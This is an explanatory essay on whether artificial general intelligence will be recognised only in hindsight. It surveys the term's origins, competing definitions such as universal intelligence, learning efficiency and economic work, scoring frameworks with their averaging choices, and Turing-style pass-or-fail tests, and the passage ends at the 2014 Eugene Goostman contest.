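# Whether AGI will be recognised only in hindsight: definitions, tests and changing standards

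## What does it mean to recognise AGI only in hindsight?

In September 2026, Greg Brockman, president of the AI company OpenAI, suggested that people may later date the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about that time (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). AGI usually means an AI system with abilities about as broad as a human's. Several of the leading AI companies say their goal is to build it, but the field has no agreed definition. Researchers differ over how broad and how strong the abilities must be, and which humans to compare them with. Until those points are settled, it is unclear what a person looking back would be recognising.

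### Narrow, general and superhuman AI

A narrow AI system does one task or a few related tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess. A general system can do or learn many different tasks, as a person can.

How many tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else. It contrasts this with the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, which were general but barely articulate. *Do we already have AGI?* (Todd, 2026) adds more examples: a bad chess program is narrow and weak, Deep Blue was narrow and strong, and GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, was perhaps general and weak. Most people who talk about AGI mean a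 system that is both general and strong.

No system is completely general. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, accepts that every real system, however broad, will be better at some problems than others. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or in people. Different problems call for different abilities, and some abilities interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast because their minds change so quickly, but they plan badly for the same reason. If Gopnik is right, "about as broad as a human's" still describes the particular spread of abilities that people happen to have, but not a single quantity that machines have been accumulating.

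Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea is older than the term AGI. In a 1965 paper quoted by Gizmodo, I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Todd reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines a superintelligence as AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

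Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, and that others use it to mean something else, such as consciousness. Someone who means superintelligence and someone who means only broad ability can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, was worried about how molecular manufacturing and AI would affect the balance between military powers. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially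 any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud doubted that machines would ever be equal to people and expected AI to develop in "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", which suggests there might be no moment of parity for anyone to notice.

Gubrud wrote the paper for a nanotechnology conference, and the phrase did not spread from there. Goertzel's circle arrived at it separately, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls editing a collection of papers on powerful AI with Cassio Pennachin "in 2002 or so". Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed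 "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the other options less. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI", but that implied that everyone else's systems, even Deep Blue, were weak. The philosopher John Searle had also given "strong AI" another meaning, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had the further attraction of echoing the psychologists' *g* factor, which IQ tests are supposed to measure.

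Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term "AGI" became popular with researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the goal of building broadly capable machines while training computers to win at games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, considered the term pejorative because it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time. She points out that some of the supposedly frivolous work on games later helped advance machine intelligence.

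Published dates for what came next disagree, partly because they refer to different events. Goertzel remembers the book coming out in 2005. Pei Wang's web page *Artificial General Intelligence* dates the start of compiling to 2001 and the book's publication to 2006. The bibliographic record for Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), *Artificial general intelligence*, gives 2007, which is the safest year to cite. In the preface, the editors wrote that they were naming a previously unnamed body of work. Todd dates the term itself to "around 2007", which fits the book but is about five years after Legg's suggestion and ten after Gubrud's paper.

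The early AGI meetings have been similarly confused. Jasmine Sun, in *agi (disambiguation)*, places the first AGI conference in Bethesda, Maryland, but the May 2006 event there was a workshop, attended by around 40 people according to Wang. The first conference took place at the University of Memphis in March 2008. Goertzel (2007), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, had advertised it as larger and more formal, and more than 130 people attended, according to the organisers' website, AGI-08 (2008).

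### Criterion, test, threshold and benchmark

People who argue about whether a machine is intelligent may be arguing about any of four things. An "employment test" proposed by AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, and quoted by Sun, helps distinguish them. It requires AI programs to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

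A criterion is a condition that is supposed to settle whether a system is generally intelligent. Nilsson's criterion is the ability to do people's jobs.

A test is a way to find out whether a system meets the criterion. For example, an employer might give a system a bookkeeper's work for three months, then judge whether the work would have been acceptable from an employee. Other employers would have to do the same for the work of paralegals, travel agents and so on.

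A threshold is the score or level at which the criterion counts as met. If the criterion is a fraction of jobs, somebody has to choose how large a fraction is enough, which might be half or nine-tenths. Each trial also needs its own threshold, since "acceptable" could mean as good as the worst bookkeeper in the firm or as good as the best.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. Nobody can arrange trials in every occupation each time a company releases a model, so a research group might write 500 short tasks drawn from 40 occupations, add a scoring rule, and publish the scores.

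A system could do very well on those 500 tasks and still fail as a bookkeeper. Mitchell has the same worry about the bar exam and other human tests that have become popular AI benchmarks, because a machine that matches a person's score will not necessarily be able to do what that person can do. Even when the testing is flawless, two people who accept Nilsson's criterion and trust the same trials can disagree about the result if one requires a system to do half of all jobs and the other requires nine-tenths.

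If everyone had agreed in advance on a threshold of nine-tenths, and on what counted as acceptable work, there would be a date when a system first reached that threshold, and people could discover the date in hindsight. Without an agreed threshold, more testing will not establish a date.

### Three readings of the hindsight claim

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, took Brockman to be making a historical claim about a period whose beginning would become obvious only in retrospect, rather than reporting that OpenAI's model had passed a test. Such a claim can mean that people recognise AGI late, that they settle its date by convention, or something closer to the question lapsing. These possibilities differ in how the disagreement ends, but they are hard to tell apart while it continues, because under each of them we would expect informed people to disagree about the same systems.

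Late recognition means that AGI already exists before there is evidence of it or agreement about it. The recognition lag is the time between a system meeting a criterion and general agreement that it did so. The lag may arise because nobody has run the right trial, or because people take years to accept the results. Similarly, Gubrud had used the term "artificial general intelligence" by 1997 whether or not Goertzel knew it, and Goertzel later discovered this fact without anyone having to decide it.

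The best evidence for late recognition would be the discovery that a system had met a criterion and threshold written down beforehand, at a time when few people believed it had. Researchers could look for this by testing an old model on tasks that nobody had thought to try. The case would be stronger if people who started from different criteria arrived at nearly the same date, since that would suggest they had all been tracking one event. A change of opinion would not be enough by itself, because people might have lowered the threshold without learning anything new about the earlier system.

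There is already some evidence of this sort, but it depends on the definition of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that AI systems still lack essential faculties by others. Anyone who concludes that the world has been slow to notice AGI therefore needs a reason to prefer the definitions that machines have met to the ones they have not.

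Dating by convention assumes that there is no sharp fact to discover about when AGI arrived. Even with a complete record of what each system could do, people would still have to choose the date afterwards, by a rule or by common agreement. Todd leans this way about the exact line, because generality and capability both come in degrees, so the point at which a system becomes general enough is "ultimately" arbitrary. Musser sees no reason to draw a precise line except having decided that "enough is enough". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that AGI no longer seemed like a moment in time, and told an interviewer that the two of them would probably not agree on the month or even the year.

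Smooth improvement would support this view, as would abilities that reach human level years apart, because reasonable criteria would then give widely scattered dates. The strongest evidence would be people who agree on all the facts about a system, including every test result, but still name different years. If one date did eventually become standard, the reasons would probably be as much social as technical, such as a famous product launch or a textbook that everybody copied. Bauschard compares AGI to the smartphone, whose era began with a device that lacked many of the features of today's phones. Similarly, a historian with every email and draft could still date the origin of the term AGI to 1997, 2002 or 2007, depending on whether the first use, the coinage that caught on, or the book matters most.

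Some dates are still better than others. Todd thinks the human level is a natural place to draw the line, and the year of the first pocket calculator would clearly be too early. The facts may narrow the choice to a handful of years without determining which one is right.

The remaining possibility is that people never agree on a date and stop asking. Sun expects something close to this: a company will declare that it has reached AGI, people will argue online about whether it counts, and the outside world will look much as it did the day before. Fortune (2026) reported that some computer scientists already avoid the term because they consider it perpetually undefined and unmeasurable. Gopnik calls it a marketing slogan, and Siegler (2026) says in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that it has become a marketing term. Even Todd, who thinks the term has a usable common meaning, would rather people talked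 about AI that can automate coding, or AI research, or most remote work.

If people are dropping the question, narrower milestones like Todd's should start to replace the term "AGI" in research papers, company charters and contracts. Rival dates for AGI's arrival would remain decades later, and nobody would try to reconcile them. Usage so far suggests otherwise. Todd acknowledges that "transformative AI", a proposed replacement defined by effects on society on the scale of the industrial revolution, has not caught on, and that almost all search traffic is for "AI" and "AGI". Sun argues that AGI is more a worldview than a technical milestone, but expects to keep using the term as shorthand.

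The three readings are partly compatible. Late recognition and dating by convention can't both hold for the same criterion, because the first requires that there be a date to discover and the second that there be none. They can both hold across different criteria. The day a system could first do nine-tenths of human jobs might be a discoverable fact, even if people would have to choose the day "AGI" arrived when no particular criterion is specified. The reading on which the question lapses is a prediction that people will lose interest in it, which they could do even if it has an answer. If they do, the claim that AGI will be recognised only in hindsight will be false, because nobody will have recognised it at all.

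## How has general intelligence been defined and scored?

To tell in hindsight when AGI arrived, people would need a criterion that could have identified the right system at the time. Researchers and companies have proposed many. Some are based on how well a system learns, and others on what it can already do. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions this way in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, and also by the range of tasks they cover, from anything at all to only the important things humans can do.

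### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed the most ambitious definition, a mathematical formula. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent can be a program, an animal or a person. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The reward is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing.

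One of their examples is a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, and the player wins a dollar by guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter wanted to combine an agent's results in this game with its results in every other game, puzzle or job that fits the same pattern. Their formula is:

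Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
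- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent would collect in that environment on average, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.
- Σ means adding up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

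Suppose the shortest description of one environment is 10 bits long and the shortest description of another is 20 bits long. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) The first environment gets a weight of 1/1,024 and the second about 1/1,000,000, so success in the first counts roughly a thousand times as much as success in the second.

Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the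 appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights will produce different scores, and perhaps a different ranking.

Nobody can compute the formula exactly, because nobody can compute K. Doing so would require showing that no shorter program produces a description of the environment. Some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones, so a short program that has been running for a year might still finish with the right description. Researchers can therefore find a program that works, but they can't in general show that it is the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to build a practical test. They describe the measure as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates get closer to the true value as computing time grows, but there is never a point at which the answer is certain.

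The formula also has no threshold for AGI. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward, is at the top of the scale, but nobody could build it because it also depends on K. The scale has no mark for human intelligence, so even with a perfect calculation, people would still have to decide how high a score AGI required.

Legg and Hutter could still rank some simple agents. They place Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one. Deep Blue would do superbly at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. This ranking is sensible if the aim is to measure generality, but the same weighting would make running a hospital count for even less than chess, because it takes far longer to describe. An agent could earn most of the available marks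 in very simple environments and still be unable to do any paid job.

The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, because it affects the length of the shortest program. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages changes this length by no more than a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small. But each extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit difference could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

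### Efficiency at learning new skills

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent on its success, however the agent achieved it. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks this gets intelligence wrong, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce high skill in a system that can't cope with anything new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after accounting for its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much practice it had), and how different the new situations are from the ones it practised on.

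Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill, and he calls skill "merely the output" of intelligence. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 200 games and the other after 20 million, they would perform equally well in a tournament, but the first is far more intelligent by his definition. Deep Blue would also score badly, because most of its skill came from its programmers.

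Chollet wants to compare general AI with people when both start from similar basic knowledge, but his definition does not set a level at which a system becomes AGI. It also gives awkward results. A system that needed a thousand times as much training as a person, but could then do almost any job, would get a low score whatever its effect on the labour market. A superb learner that had not yet learned anything would score highly, even though it could not do a single useful task.

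Legg and Hutter raise the same difficulty by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly, but the adult knows to avoid mistakes that the child makes. People seem to use "intelligent" for both qualities. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) similarly describes efficient learning as surely one sign of intelligence, but calls it doubtful that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to it.

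Applying the definition requires a good record of what a system has already seen. Outsiders rarely have one for commercial language models, so they can't easily tell whether a model has solved a new problem or reproduced a memorised answer to a similar one. This is one way AGI could be recognised late. A very efficient learner might exist for some time before anyone gave it the chance to learn something impressive, or could show that it had been learning rather than relying on memorised answers.

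### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Contracts later used this wording. The definition resembles Nilsson's employment test but sets a higher standard, since Nilsson required only that machines do people's jobs acceptably.

"Most" seems to mean more than half, but the charter doesn't specify what to count. In an economy with 60 builders and carers who earn £20,000 each and 40 office workers who earn £60,000 each, an AI system might outperform all the office workers and none of the others. It would beat people at 40% of the jobs, but those jobs account for two-thirds of all wages. Whether it is AGI would depend on whether "most" refers to jobs or wages. Assessors would also have to decide whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones, and how much supervision a "highly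 autonomous" system may have.

The economy changes too. When machines take over a kind of work and make it cheap, people often spend their money on something else, and the work that still commands high prices may be the work machines can't do. A system might outperform people at most of the work of 2018 without ever outperforming them at most of the work of its own day. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly object that testing would require an ever-growing set of tasks. Fixing a list of occupations in advance would solve this, but the test would then measure an economy that no longer existed.

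The definition may be too broad, because it refers to "systems" in the plural. A thousand specialised programs, each excellent at only one occupation, could arguably qualify together. If most paid work were physical, the definition may also exclude a system that could think about any subject as well as any person but had no body. No individual human would come close to qualifying, since nobody is a better surgeon, plumber and translator than the people who do those jobs.

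OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also describes AGI without mentioning work, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could plausibly fit that description and still perform poorly as an employee, for instance because it needed constant supervision. The company now seems to put less weight on the concept of AGI. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that Altman published in April 2026 focus more on the present than the charter did.

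### Levels of AGI and comparisons with people

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold with a series of thresholds. Their *Levels of AGI* framework places each system on a grid according to its performance, meaning how well it does compared with people, and its generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it does that well.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out the levels. A "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as a Virtuoso system, but a narrow one. The general-purpose systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent.

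Under this framework, one person could say that AGI had arrived by 2024 and another that it had not, and both could be right, because the first meant Emerging AGI and the second meant Competent AGI. Their disagreement is much easier to resolve than one between people who don't know which level they mean. But the framework can't be used to determine which level should be called simply "AGI".

The two scales are also less separate than a grid suggests, because how general a system is depends on the level of performance required. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the framework's definition of generality, which counts the tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". A system that matches the median skilled adult on 70 tasks out of 100, but reaches the 90th percentile on only 20 of them, would be general by the Competent standard and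 narrow by the Expert one.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework treats generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to assess AI agents, also reports this criticism. If "most" means more than half, a system that met the standard on 49 tasks out of 100 would be in the same category as AlphaGo, and meeting it on two more would make the system general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead suggest five degrees of generality, which describe systems more precisely, but anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer would still have to choose one degree as the threshold.

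In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team that included Legg and Morris proposed a more exact way to compare AI with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

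Burnell and colleagues would test each faculty with a range of tasks that the AI system had never seen, and have an independent organisation check the tasks and results. A large sample of adults, representative of the population except that all would have at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States), would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms. The team keeps the ten scores separate, and distinguishes a system that falls below the median on at least one faculty, one that beats the median on all ten, and one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten.

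Beating the median on every faculty is considerably harder than being average overall. By definition, half the sample falls below the median on any given faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them ((½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024). People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, so the true share would be larger, but most people would still fail. A critic could reasonably complain that the standard excludes most humans, even though humans are the evidence that general intelligence is possible. A defender could reply that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will struggle with things that most people can do.

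Burnell and colleagues have proposed a scale, but no existing system has been placed on it yet. Their published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and they acknowledge that good tests are lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### Scoring GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored real systems in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They based the scoring on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different mental tests and finding which abilities tend to go together. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory to some extent.

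Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the theory and made each worth 10 points, for a total of 100. They divided each domain into smaller abilities with example tasks, which anyone can use to grade a system by hand. The published scores are:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
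| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's scores are uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, such as the ending of a story that a user showed it last week. Both models scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

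Nobody appears to have published a score for a later model. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still uses the same ten domains and scores to measure machine ability. The 57% figure therefore describes a model from 2025 and is not evidence about GPT-6 Astra, whose release prompted Brockman's remark.

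The threshold is 100%, which is higher than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say a perfect score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, rather than anyone with a college degree. Khoja, one of the co-authors, has used a slightly lower mark for forecasting. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In an undated note on the article, Khoja reports being more confident in the forecast after seeing newer models.

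Psychologists drew up the list of abilities used in the psychometric approach before anyone was arguing about these machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, counts this as a strength because a system can't pass by excelling at a favourable selection of tasks, and nobody can drop a domain after seeing the results without announcing a revision. The paper also finds the definition unclear about whether a system must act on its own initiative or need only answer a person's prompts well.

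The list suits people better than machines in some respects. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and a blind adult most of those for visual processing, though neither would lack general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure "the capabilities of the mind", so a system with full marks might be unable to make a bed. They also leave out specialised economic know-how, so a system could score 100% and have little effect on jobs, or score 80% and replace half the workforce.

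It is also hard to be sure that a task has what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Khoja and Hiscott give an example from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out the missing piece of a visual pattern. Models shown the images did worse than most humans, but when researchers described the same puzzles in words, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most humans. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' remaining difficulty was probably with seeing rather than reasoning. If so, lowering their scores for both reasoning and vision penalises the same weakness twice.

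### How the averaging rule can decide the verdict

Adding up ten equally weighted scores amounts to taking their arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would score 90%.

The geometric mean is found by multiplying the same scores together and taking the tenth root. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so the system's geometric mean is 0%.

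If a law or contract defined AGI as a score of 90% or more, the forgetful system would qualify under the arithmetic mean but score zero under the geometric mean, even with the same tests, domain scores and pass mark. The choice of mean can also change which of two systems ranks higher. A system that scores 80% in every domain has a mean of 80% either way, so it ranks below the forgetful system under the arithmetic mean and above it under the geometric mean.

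Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn against relying on their total score. They write that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have "a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend publishing the full profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent, however many points it earns for speed.

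Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turned this objection into an alternative score. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. The average is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1, the geometric mean when *p* is 0 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. As *p* falls, the lowest score has more influence on the result. Fourati calculates the result for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages them. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58%, the total Fourati worked from, to 24%.

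These figures also depend on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scores zero in memory storage, which makes its geometric mean 0%. Fourati reports 16% because he replaced each zero with one-millionth of full marks. That replacement would also raise the system with nine perfect scores from 0% to 25%. Using one-billionth instead would lower GPT-5's result to about 8%. No experiment determines how small the constant should be, so it is hard to attach much meaning to the exact percentage.

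The choice of average arises again within each domain. GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, even though it got zero for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean would cut the reasoning score from 70% to 19%. The weights also matter. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a system that scored zero on both could not get more than 50%, however well it reasoned.

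There are reasonable arguments for both kinds of average. A system that forgets everything overnight can't get to know a client or learn a job from experience, and skill at calculus does not make up for that. This favours a rule that lowers the score sharply for gaps. But a geometric mean gives zero both to a system that lacks one ability and to one that lacks all ten, which surely misrepresents how much they can do. People with severe amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation, and few would say that they have no general intelligence.

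The choice of average makes no difference at Hendrycks and colleagues' own threshold of 100%, because any of these averages reaches 100% only if every domain does. It matters when the pass mark is lower, and how much it matters depends on the mark. To reach 95% with nine perfect scores, a system would need 50% in the remaining domain by the arithmetic mean and about 60% by the geometric mean, which is not a large difference. The averages disagree most when the pass mark is low enough for a system to reach it by the arithmetic mean despite scoring zero in one domain.

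The rule for combining scores also affects how sudden progress looks. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 54%. The same improvement would look like a small step or something like the arrival of AGI, depending on which mean was used.

People can even disagree about whether the zero is correct. Developers get round poor memory by giving the model large amounts of text or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they are no substitute for real long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They accept the drawback that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its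 harness, the software around it that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. They compare this to concluding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a model could keep reliable notes for months, its memory might score zero under the first approach and high under the second, whatever the averaging rule.

### Is any intelligence general?

Some critics think it is a mistake to try to score general intelligence, because there is no such thing. Gopnik argues this from the trade-offs between different abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue it from how little people can do. Evolution made humans good at what they needed for survival, such as walking and recognising objects, and these feel easy even though they are hard for machines. Chess feels hard, but an ordinary computer can run a program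 that beats Magnus Carlsen, who is often called the greatest chess player of all time. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They argue that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They call the brain general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, with enough time, memory and data, not because people are good at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

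They have the stronger argument, because any laptop can also compute anything computable, given enough time and memory, without being generally intelligent. A better reply doesn't need the claim about brains. A microphone can cover the range of human hearing even though that range is limited and a bit arbitrary, and an AI system could cover the range of human abilities in the same way. Chollet takes roughly this position, conceding that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense" while using it as the benchmark.

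Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms, and they deny that their complaint is only about wording. The name of a goal influences what researchers build, and a field that aims to copy human abilities may neglect useful things that people can't do. This is a fair criticism of AGI as a goal, but it doesn't show that nobody could tell whether a system had reached it.

They also invoke the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single method of learning is best for every problem. The theorem averages performance over all possible problems equally, including ones with no pattern to learn. It counts against anyone who expects a system to excel at everything. It has less force against Legg and Hutter's definition, which gives simple environments more weight, and hardly any against definitions that require only the range of abilities that people have.

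Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important they can do, and can also fill gaps in what humans can do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This avoids the word "general", but someone would still have to decide which tasks are important and how quickly a system must learn.

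## Which pass-or-fail tests were proposed, and have machines passed them?

Several researchers and technologists have proposed calling a machine intelligent once it can do one demanding activity, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earning a university degree. They were trying to avoid choosing a pass mark, which a score out of 100 needs before it can give a yes-or-no answer. Alan Turing's imitation game is the oldest of these tests and the only famous one that researchers have run repeatedly under controlled conditions. AI systems have now passed its standard version. Most of the other tests have never had a formal trial.

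### Turing's game and his two forecasts

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. In its original form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, whom the interrogator cannot see, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing wanted to know whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play.

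Turing's criterion is whether a machine fools the interrogator as often as a man does, and it sets no fixed percentage or time limit. If men fooled the interrogator in 40 games out of 100, a machine would have to do so about 40 times too. Later in the paper, Turing has a man play against the machine. Most researchers since have used a simpler version, in which a machine and a person of either sex both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

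Turing chose conversation because it lets the interrogator bring up almost any subject. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The imagined reply to the sum, given after about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing admitted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose the game, which means that failing proves little. He called this objection "a very strong one", but thought it would not matter if a machine did well, so passing would still count in its favour.

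The paper also contains two forecasts, which people often confuse with the criterion. In one, Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, so the machine would fool people at least 30% of the time. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the five minutes and the 70% belong to this prediction, not to the test. As a pass mark, 30% would be lenient, since an interrogator who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time.

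Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, educated opinion and the use of words would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This is a criterion of social recognition, so checking it would mean studying how people speak rather than testing machines. The prediction could come true because machines had improved or because "thinking" had taken on a looser meaning, and it could remain false for decades after a machine had won the imitation game. Turing had called it absurd to settle whether machines can think by opinion poll, so he presumably did not expect the change in speech to prove anything about machines.

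People now casually say that a chatbot is thinking, but anyone who says it in earnest can still expect an argument. Four academics at the University of California, San Diego wrote in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. In the university's own report, Erika Johnson called this conclusion controversial and described the strong reactions it provokes.

### The Eugene Goostman contest

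In June 2014 the University of Reading ran a contest at the Royal Society in London. After five-minute conversations, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of the 30 judges (33%) that it was human. The organisers announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time, because the result was above their 30% threshold.

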